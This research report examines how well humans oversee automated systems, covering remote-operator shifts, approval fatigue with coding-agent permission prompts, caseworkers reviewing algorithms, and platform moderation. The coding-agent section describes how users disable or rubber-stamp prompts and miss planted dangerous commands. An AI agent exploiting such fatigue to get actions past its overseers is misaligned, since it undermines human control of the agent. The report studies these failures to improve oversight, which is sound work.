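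Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the longest, and half of them may fall at night, so fatigue is a concern. But a quiet 12 hours may be easier than eight hours of constant requests. May Mobility's schedule gives people the most regular rest. At Tesla, three breaks divide the work into periods averaging nearly two hours.

Regular breaks require more staff. May Mobility's agents spend 80 minutes of each shift on breaks, so keeping one seat filled throughout a shift takes about 1.2 people. On the same schedule, a company would need about 84 agents at work to keep 70 available at every moment. Waymo lets tired agents log out and automatically reassigns their tasks. This is sensible on an ordinary day, but during a surge each agent who logs out leaves more work for the rest, so staff may feel pressure to continue when they most need a break.

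None of the companies published error rates by hour of shift, so the safest schedule is unknown. A good start would be to compare mistakes in the first and last hours of a shift, adjusting for the time of day and the number of requests.

### Approving what software agents do

AI coding agents write software and can also run commands, change files and connect to other services. Many ask the user for permission before each step, which makes the user their supervisor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes people who switch off these prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. Answering 200 prompts at 20 seconds each would take more than an hour.

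The same paper examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. These figures do not show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they come from reports of problems rather than a sample of ordinary sessions.

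Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to permission prompts. The company's usage data are consistent with this. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may just need changing more often. A high approval rate is reasonable when almost every command is harmless.

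An experiment in the same announcement gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

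This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a stream of routine ones, and it suggests that they miss more as the stream continues. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline in detection comes from comparing different people. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest, fatigue would explain only part of the decline.

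Field data also show people approving more of the agents' work over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked finished code changes from AI agents, rather than individual commands. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people declined in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

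Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved, and the researchers did not directly measure its quality. Even at the end, most reviews did not result in approval. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may reflect a growing backlog.

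In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

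Asking people about their overall workload can also be misleading. In the survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. An employer who responds to the lower workload by giving each developer more agents to supervise may be adding to the hardest part of the job.

Repeated approval can also make a tool too permissive. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A tool that learned permissions from their past choices could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as consent, and start allowing actions that they had never properly considered.

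Anthropic responded by letting an automated check approve or block most actions, and it began making this the default in August 2026. In the experiment, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, more than people did. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked, so the experiment does not show how often the check interrupts work needlessly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

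Reducing the number of prompts should help, but the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so the prompts also need to be easier to judge. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. Careful developers may do both, so the finding does not prove that showing changes makes anyone more careful. An experiment could test this by planting the same dangerous command in prompts that show its effects and in prompts that show only the command.

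## Reviewers of individual algorithmic decisions

Case reviewers in welfare offices, employment services, banks and insurance companies face much the same choice as a developer answering a coding agent's permission prompt, but each of their decisions affects a person who may lose money, a job or a place on a course. Many reviewers could spend several minutes on a case and find information that the software does not have. Some correct the software's mistakes, while others approve nearly everything or make the results worse.

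### What the reviewer sees and what disagreement costs

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate reports that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows the worker a risk score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, explains that the tool estimates each child's risk of being reported to the hotline again and risk of being removed from home. It displays only the highest score in the case, so if the case involves one child with scores of 15 and 17, the worker sees 17. The worker also knows what the caller said and can look through hundreds of items in the county's records.

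A worker who disagrees with a low score can send the case for investigation without asking anyone, but needs a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigating if the child's score for removal from home is 18 or more.

Caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service see an algorithm's recommendation but no score. The algorithm suggests that a jobseeker should search alone, get job search assistance from a private provider, or receive more intensive support such as training. The caseworker then holds a remote meeting, works through 11 standard questions and makes the decision. The caseworker can also correct the data and rerun the algorithm. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) reports that in 2022 caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance that the algorithm had not recommended. They also had to record a reason for withholding it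 when the algorithm had recommended it, but were otherwise free to disagree.

The clearest description of a reviewer's screen in hiring and lending comes from an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Professionals saw two applicants side by side. The screen listed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, with plus or minus signs to show how the AI rated each item, and an overall grade at the bottom. Reviewers could choose the lower-graded applicant with one click, without giving a reason.

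At a health insurer, a doctor may review a claim that software has marked for denial because the treatment does not match the diagnosis. The doctor can open the patient's records before deciding, but this takes much longer than agreeing with the software.

An employer that asks for a reason only when staff disagree with the algorithm gets a useful record of their thinking, but also makes it quicker to agree. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements too would reduce this imbalance, though staff would have to write a little more.

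### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a result

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from a German internet research institute, describes how it worked. A clerk collected 24 pieces of information, partly through an interview on the computer, and the system scored each from 0 to 8. The interview questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, such as the 22 available for the question about the main obstacle to finding work.

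The system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could get very little help, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that they had no right of appeal. A correction by the clerk was therefore one of their few protections.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that job-centre clerks changed the computer's result in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work.

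*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who disliked the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. It points to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance of their work, managers and working conditions. Panoptykon also reported that clerks lacked time and feared repercussions from their superiors, though some believed the process was objective. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a profile.

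The purpose of the system probably discouraged overrides too. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country. A manager who accepted that aim could easily see frequent corrections as a failure by staff. A later article, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), groups the influences on Polish caseworkers into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training clerks to be more sceptical would address only part of the problem, since many were already sceptical.

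The 0.58% figure also understates how much influence clerks had. They chose which interview answers to enter, so they could change a person's profile without the system recording an override. HIIG found that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe similar workarounds that avoided openly correcting the system. This may have helped individuals, but the override rate did not include these disagreements. The government abandoned the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the law behind it was unconstitutional.

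A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg provides firmer evidence that a prediction can change how caseworkers behave, possibly because they fear blame. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed data on 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers from 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each jobseeker would be unemployed, but caseworkers saw the predictions for only a random half. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

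Caseworkers gave more attention to people the algorithm predicted would find work quickly. They were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month with these people, who also left unemployment sooner. When caseworkers had no prediction, they made no extra effort for people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so they were probably not just pursuing easy successes.

Arni and Körtner think that the prediction made caseworkers easier to blame. If someone with good prospects stays unemployed, a supervisor can ask what the caseworker did wrong, but if the person's prospects were poor, the caseworker has an excuse. This explanation is plausible because supervisors discussed performance figures with many caseworkers. But the experiment did not measure fear of blame directly, and the caseworkers had no recommendation to overrule. The experiment shows that a prediction can change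 how caseworkers divide their attention even when the decision is entirely theirs.

### Correcting wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Allegheny hotline provides a rare test of whether reviewers notice errors in real cases. A software fault sometimes returned zeros when the tool looked up a family's records, so a family with a long history with the county could appear to have none. Fogliato and colleagues later calculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the displayed scores for 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. They left out cases where workers had no discretion.

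| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most scores were close to the correct figure, but even a small error could remove the flag that required a supervisor's approval. Of the 2,849 cases that should have had the flag, 1,958 appeared without it.

Workers investigated more of the cases whose displayed scores were too low, whereas simply following the screen would have led them to investigate fewer. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. These investigations also seem to have been justified, since the odds that the county then offered the family services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. Workers also investigated cases that should have been flagged about as often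 when the flag was missing as when it appeared.

These workers used the tool, so they did not avoid its errors simply by ignoring it. After the county introduced it, they investigated 77% of the highest-risk cases, up from 65%, and 49% of other cases, down from 61%. They still departed from the score when the rest of the evidence pointed elsewhere.

The study is weaker evidence that workers recognised the scores as wrong. The fault probably affected families with more recorded history more often, because a false zero matters only if the real number is higher. Workers may have reacted to a serious history in the records without noticing anything odd about the score. The difference matters little to the child, but it means an employer can't assume that the same workers would report a faulty system.

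The measure of success is also incomplete. The county learned whether a family needed services only if it investigated, so a case that a worker wrongly closed without investigating does not count as an error. County staff also decide whether to offer services, so an offer does not prove that the child would otherwise have come to harm.

Workers may have been less good at resisting false alarms. In 41 cases, the tool wrongly displayed the flag that required a supervisor's approval to close the case. Workers investigated these cases more often than similar ones, and fewer of the investigations led to services. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if needing approval discouraged workers from closing cases.

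### When discretion made results worse

Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 Swedish caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so caseworkers had similar clients. This makes it safer than in most such studies to attribute differences in caseworkers' results to their decisions.

Caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases overall, but they did so far more often when it recommended a programme. They left the jobseeker to search alone in 54% of those cases. When the algorithm recommended searching alone, they sent the jobseeker to a programme only 9% of the time. Rambjer had to infer many decisions from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months, so some apparent disagreements may have been delays.

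A caseworker may have good reason to disagree even with an accurate prediction. The algorithm estimated who would struggle to find work, but the people who struggle most do not always benefit most from a programme. Rambjer therefore tested the decisions in two ways.

The first test was whether caseworkers gave help to the people who needed it most. If they did, the people they left to search alone should have found jobs at a high rate. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate among people left to search alone would have been 1.3 percentage points higher if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people instead. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random selection.

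The second test compared people who met caseworkers with different override rates. Going from no overrides to the average rate reduced the share in full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After 12 months the effect on employment was no longer statistically clear, but total earnings were still about 3% lower. People on a programme may have less time to look for work, which could make overrides look worse in the short term. But Rambjer found that most of the employment loss came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes, not how many they sent.

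This is a poor result for the caseworkers, because the algorithm was not very good. The agency reported that the algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on people's postcodes, and many of the job outcomes in its training data were missing. The agency updated it in April 2023.

Before caseworkers saw the algorithm's ranking, the agency had also made it worse by adding rules that favoured people who had been unemployed for longer. Only about 5% of caseworkers outperformed the original ranking.

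The reasons caseworkers recorded help explain the result. The table covers people whom caseworkers left to search alone even though the algorithm recommended job search assistance. It compares their employment rate with 55.6%, the rate Rambjer estimates if all jobseekers had searched alone.

| Caseworker's reason | People | Difference in employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
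| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from another organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Ineligible because of a position on a company board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the help | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

When a jobseeker had a job lined up, the caseworkers had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They were also fairly good at identifying people with strong prospects, which suggests that poor forecasting does not explain the whole result. They did much worse when they accepted a jobseeker's refusal of help. The algorithm lacked that information too, but a refusal is a poor sign that the person can manage alone. The two reasons in between concern eligibility and other support, so their low employment rates do not show that caseworkers misjudged anyone's prospects.

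These comparisons are approximate, because people usually became eligible for job search assistance only after about six to eight months of unemployment. Still, they suggest a cheap improvement. The agency could keep allowing overrides for people about to start work, and ask caseworkers to look more closely before letting someone decline help.

### Bias from the machine and from the reviewer

Reviewers can reduce unequal treatment by an algorithm. In Allegheny County, workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of nine percentage points. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of cases by score alone, the gap would have been 15 points. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score differently depending on race, and the gap was smaller because workers also considered other evidence.

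Reviewers can narrow the gap between groups without improving decisions, as the Swedish results show. Rambjer found that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers compensated by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment among the Swedish-born then fell, while employment among immigrants did not change. An agency may still prefer the more equal distribution, but it should know how the correction affected employment.

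The Commission's experiment tested whether professionals would resist an openly discriminatory system. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 528 people to do sums and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. The researchers used the results to build AI models that predicted how well an applicant would work or repay. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left both out.

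The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and part of their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The researchers told people with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

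Despite the warning, participants followed the discriminatory system no less than others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its system closely, however. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by following either system completely. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's modest influence was enough to pass on discrimination, even though participants often rejected its suggestions.

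Without AI, participants favoured women and German applicants. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. With the generic system, participants discriminated against women and Italians. A company that had tested its staff only without AI would not have predicted the bias against women, because in that test the staff favoured women.

Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, to about the same extent with the fair system, with the generic system and without AI. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans tended to favour Germans while Italians favoured Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found no evidence for their concern that people might use a fair recommendation as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely. The danger was that people could override fair recommendations as well as biased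 ones.

The design of the screen made this more likely. The fair system used age, education, income and interview score. Reviewers saw the same four items plus gender and nationality, which the designers had deliberately kept out of the model. Reviewers could weigh the four shared items differently, but they could not look up a reference or ask a question.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, between April 2023 and July 2025. It compared how often recruiters and an algorithm selected qualified women and men. The company's search results hide candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender. Recruiters searching alone produced fairer lists than the algorithm alone, and those who looked at the algorithm's suggestions before searching produced the fairest lists.

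This is encouraging because the recruiters were doing real work and the sample was large. But recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two groups of jobs may have differed in other ways. The study also measured whom recruiters viewed and contacted, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired. Hiding gender probably helped, although a CV can still suggest it.

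In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the Commission's researchers found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving such guidance, monitoring outcomes and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Monitoring is the most important of these, because a preference for one group becomes visible only across many choices between two applicants, each of which can look reasonable by itself.

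### Denials approved in about a second

Reviewing insurance claims can be a formality even when the reviewer is highly qualified. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The software compared the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, it passed the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial.

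According to internal documents obtained by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Doctors may not have looked at every claim, even briefly. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could approve 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds, without opening the patients' files.

Social workers who screen child referrals in London also work under pressure. They told Nesta, a British innovation charity, that their employers expect them to process 10 to 15 cases a day. At 15 cases a day, they have about half an hour per case, far longer than a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each claim.

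Cigna replied that the reports were misleading. It said PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and applied to common, low-cost procedures. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not prevent anyone from getting care.

The company has a point about complexity. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a computer can check the codes reliably, and a doctor may have little to add. But then the doctor's signature gives the patient no extra protection and makes the denial look like a medical judgement. If some patients need the test for a reason that the code does not show, a doctor has to open the file to find out. Denying a claim after treatment can also leave the patient with a bill. The reported speed does not show how many denials were wrong, but doctors working that fast could not have found many of the errors.

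Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, but did not decide whether Cigna's denials were lawful.

Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make decisions about medical necessity, so an insurer cannot leave a denial to AI alone. This would not by itself prevent what the reporters described, because Cigna's doctors did sign the denials. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Signing a batch of 50 unopened files would be hard to reconcile with that rule. An insurer could still give its doctors too little time, so a regulator would need to check how long they spend on reviews and which records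 they open.

### What the more successful reviewers had

The reviewers in Allegheny County and at Jobindex had advantages that others lacked. The table compares the information and time available in each case.

| Setting | Information beyond the software's | Time and knowledge of the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The phone call and the county's full records | Access to the records throughout; many workers had done the job without the tool | Workers often departed from scores that were too low |
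| Jobindex | The recruiter's own search of more than 180,000 CVs | About 106 CVs viewed per job | The most gender-fair lists |
| Swedish employment service | A meeting with the jobseeker | No permanent caseworker for each person | Lower employment after six months |
| Polish job centres | An interview, though its answers also fed the score | Little time, according to clerks | Very few open corrections |
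| Commission experiment | None, apart from gender and nationality with the fair system | Twelve choices between strangers | Reviewers passed on discrimination |
| Cigna | Patient records, which doctors reportedly did not open | 1.2 seconds on average | Unknown |

Reviewers benefit most from information that remains correct when the software is wrong. In Allegheny County, the fault affected the figures the tool used, but workers could still see the family's correct history in the county's records. If the fault had corrupted those records too, workers would have had only the phone call to help them spot a misleading score. An employer that wants reviewers to catch errors should therefore check whether they and the software get their information from the same source.

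Extra information is not enough, though. Swedish caseworkers spoke to every jobseeker and still did worse than the algorithm, partly because they gave weight to things that did not predict employment. They probably had little chance to learn this, because a local office takes over once a caseworker assigns someone to a programme, and even people searching alone may see a different caseworker next time. In the Commission's interviews, professionals also complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Sending caseworkers the outcomes of their past overrides would cost little, since the Swedish agency already records many of those outcomes.

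Experience seems to help reviewers only if they keep using it, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. Many Allegheny workers had learned to interpret the records before the tool was introduced, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may have helped them. But Rambjer found that the better Swedish caseworkers were no more experienced than the others, though they overruled the algorithm less often. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI system, apparently because they had stopped paying attention.

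Independent information helps reviewers only if they have time to look at it. None of these studies varied how much time reviewers had, so they do not show how many minutes a good review takes. An agency could find out by giving a random group of caseworkers twice as long per case and comparing their results with those of their colleagues.

A similar trial could test whether workers catch more errors when the screen shows the figures behind a score. The Allegheny tool displayed the score without them. Fogliato and colleagues point out that workers who saw the figures might have noticed the false zeros. But the workers might also have trusted those figures and stopped opening the original records, which had the correct information.

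## Staff who handle escalated content and alarms

A caseworker who reviews a benefit claim usually finishes the case, whereas a content moderator can remove a threat from the platform but someone else may decide whether to tell the police. AI companies that find threats in users' chats and schools whose cameras search for guns divide the work in a similar way. A case can stop or lose information at each handover.

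### From an automated flag to the police

When someone posts a threat on Facebook, software may delete the post, show it to fewer people or queue it for a human reviewer. The software prioritizes posts that are severe, spreading quickly or likely to break a rule, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). People still handle most threats. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU but only 11% of its removals for violence and incitement. When the software misses a threat, a reviewer will probably see it only if a user reports it.

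According to X, formerly Twitter, when someone reports a post as illegal, the first reviewer checks it against X's own rules, then against local law if the rules do not justify removing it worldwide. An unclear case can go to colleagues for a second or third opinion, then to policy or legal specialists, and finally to the company's lawyers. X passes what it learns from the lawyers' cases back to the reviewers.

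This escalation process depends on the first reviewer having doubts. A reviewer who confidently misreads a threat as a joke has no reason to escalate it. The process also mainly determines what happens to the post. If a threat plainly breaks the rules, the first reviewer can remove it without considering whether its author is dangerous.

Reports of child sexual exploitation take a more direct route to police. When X's automated systems remove child sexual exploitation material, the company immediately reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that passes reports to police. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists more than 2.6 million reports to NCMEC in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. Over 660,000 of them concerned inappropriate interactions with children, a category that includes cases where a child appears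 to be in imminent danger. Few cases stop inside the company under this arrangement, but the people who receive the reports have to find the urgent ones.

Meta plans to keep people in charge of other decisions about contacting the police, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. The moderator who first reads a threat can therefore remove it, but the decision to alert the police may rest with someone later in the review process.

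### Moderators and the languages they read

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation every six months, including their moderators' language skills and the error rates of their automated systems. Meta's figures for the first half of 2025 show how unevenly it staffs different languages. The reviewers in the table work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the last column gives the share of Facebook posts that Meta acted on automatically and later restored.

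| Language | Reviewers | Automated actions later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

A low reversal rate in a language does not show that the software works well in it. Meta had no reviewer for Irish, so some wrongly removed Irish posts may have stayed down. People who use a language with few speakers may also complain less often. Meta points out that moderators can judge some material, such as nudity, without knowing the language, and it had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for such content. But the meaning of a threat or an insult can depend on slang or local politics.

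Other platforms had larger gaps. In an older report, X listed English as the primary language for 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators and Italian for only one. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. The Media Leader, using company reports from 2023 and 2024, reports that 16 million EU users of X had no moderator for their national language.

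### What the error rates mean

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures platforms gave for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
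| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Because most posts are harmless, Facebook can miss half of the violations and still report near-perfect accuracy. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that catches half of the violations and makes no other mistakes is right 99.95% of the time.

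The platforms may also define recall differently. TikTok's recall of 93.8% is the same figure that Social Media Today reported for the share of violating content TikTok's systems acted on without human review. If TikTok calculated recall this way, it left out every violation that nobody found. YouTube's figure, taken literally, would mean its software missed more than 99% of violations, which suggests that YouTube used another definition or made a mistake.

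Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of items, so even at 200 billion, there could be up to 200 million mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

### What happens when users complain

Complaints also provide evidence on these errors but, like other appeals, cover only the decisions that someone contested. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

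TikTok reversed its decision in about 7.1 million of the 15.4 million complaints it decided. This high reversal rate can be consistent with its claim that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct, because users complained about only a small share of them. The reversals equal roughly 2.8% of the 259 million moderation actions TikTok took on its own initiative, close to the 2.4% error rate implied by its claim. The comparison is approximate, because complaints can concern older decisions and ones that people made. Many users with a wrongly removed post probably never complain, so TikTok's true error rate could well be higher than either figure.

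Software made 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored about 55 items for every 100 complaints about those removals. For violence and incitement, where people made most removals, it restored 16 per 100. Human reviewers may have made fewer mistakes than software, or the people handling complaints may have been more inclined to agree with decisions made by other people. The type of content also matters, since software made almost all of the spam removals, yet Facebook restored only 27 items per 100 complaints about them.

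Facebook also let people complain when it left up something they had reported. It received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary posts and removed about 190,000 posts as a result. Unlike appeals against removals, these complaints reveal some of the violations Facebook missed.

A user who loses an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies decided 7,770 cases in the second half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them, according to Maynard. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that they ruled against Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because very few users take a dispute this far and those who do may have unusually strong cases.

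The dispute bodies' decisions are also not binding, though platforms must engage with them in good faith, according to Courthouse News. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 491 decisions, of which 295 went against it, and said it had implemented the decision in 32% of disputes. If that percentage covers all 491, Facebook implemented about half of the adverse decisions.

### Which figures can be compared

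The number of moderation decisions is easy to compare for only some platforms, although the European Commission says its standard reporting template, first used for the second half of 2025, makes such comparisons easy. Trujillo and colleagues checked the reports against the Commission's database of individual decisions, which should record the same actions. Facebook's totals were fairly close, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on user content, but the database had only 170,000.

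Staff numbers are even harder to compare. Platforms may count a moderator who speaks several languages more than once, and X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators not tied to any language, without explaining what they do. Meta's Spanish and Portuguese reviewers, who made up about two-thirds of its EU-language total in the first half of 2025, also handle posts from outside the EU.

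Error rates by language have similar problems. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported theirs by country instead, which hides differences between, say, Dutch and French posts in Belgium.

It is safer to compare a platform's reversal rate with its own earlier rates, provided its method has not changed, than with those of other platforms. Comparisons between platforms require caution because companies define complaints differently. YouTube, for example, suspended about 1.5 million users for making unfounded complaints, so its low reversal rate may reflect many baseless complaints as well as good decisions.

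### Fewer moderators

The number of Meta's EU moderators fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its report for the first half of the year, according to Social Media Today. Because many of these reviewers also cover countries outside the EU, the total does not show how much moderation European users lost. TikTok's decline began earlier and has lasted longer. In August 2025 it put several hundred British trust and safety jobs at risk, saying it was concentrating the work in fewer locations and using more AI.

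In March 2026, Meta said it would rely less on outside contractors because newer AI systems were better at spotting scams, celebrity impersonation and adult sexual solicitation. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes the company's claim that these systems "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". Meta also wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people continue to make decisions about account appeals and reports to law enforcement.

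This division is sensible in principle, but Meta also uses the first reviewers' decisions to train its software, and it audits random samples of decisions by both people and machines. If it cuts too many of these reviewers, fewer people will be able to notice when the software starts making a new kind of mistake. The specialists who remain can correct only the cases that reach them. Meta could test its claim publicly by reporting, for each language and type of content, how often it reversed decisions before and after the change.

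### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the 18-year-old whom police later named as the suspect.

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems first flagged the account, according to the company's statement in The Standard. The user had described scenes of gun violence over several days in June 2025. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and some thought the posts pointed to real violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that management decided against it. The employees who had reviewed the account could raise concerns internally but did not have the final say on whether to alert police.

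OpenAI said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. The Standard quotes the threshold as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", whereas eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* has "credible and imminent". A believable plan with no date would meet only the first version. Both versions require a plan, and someone can be dangerous without having described one to a chatbot.

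After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until police had named the suspect. Banning someone without a referral to the police can therefore leave the police uninformed and the company with less information than before.

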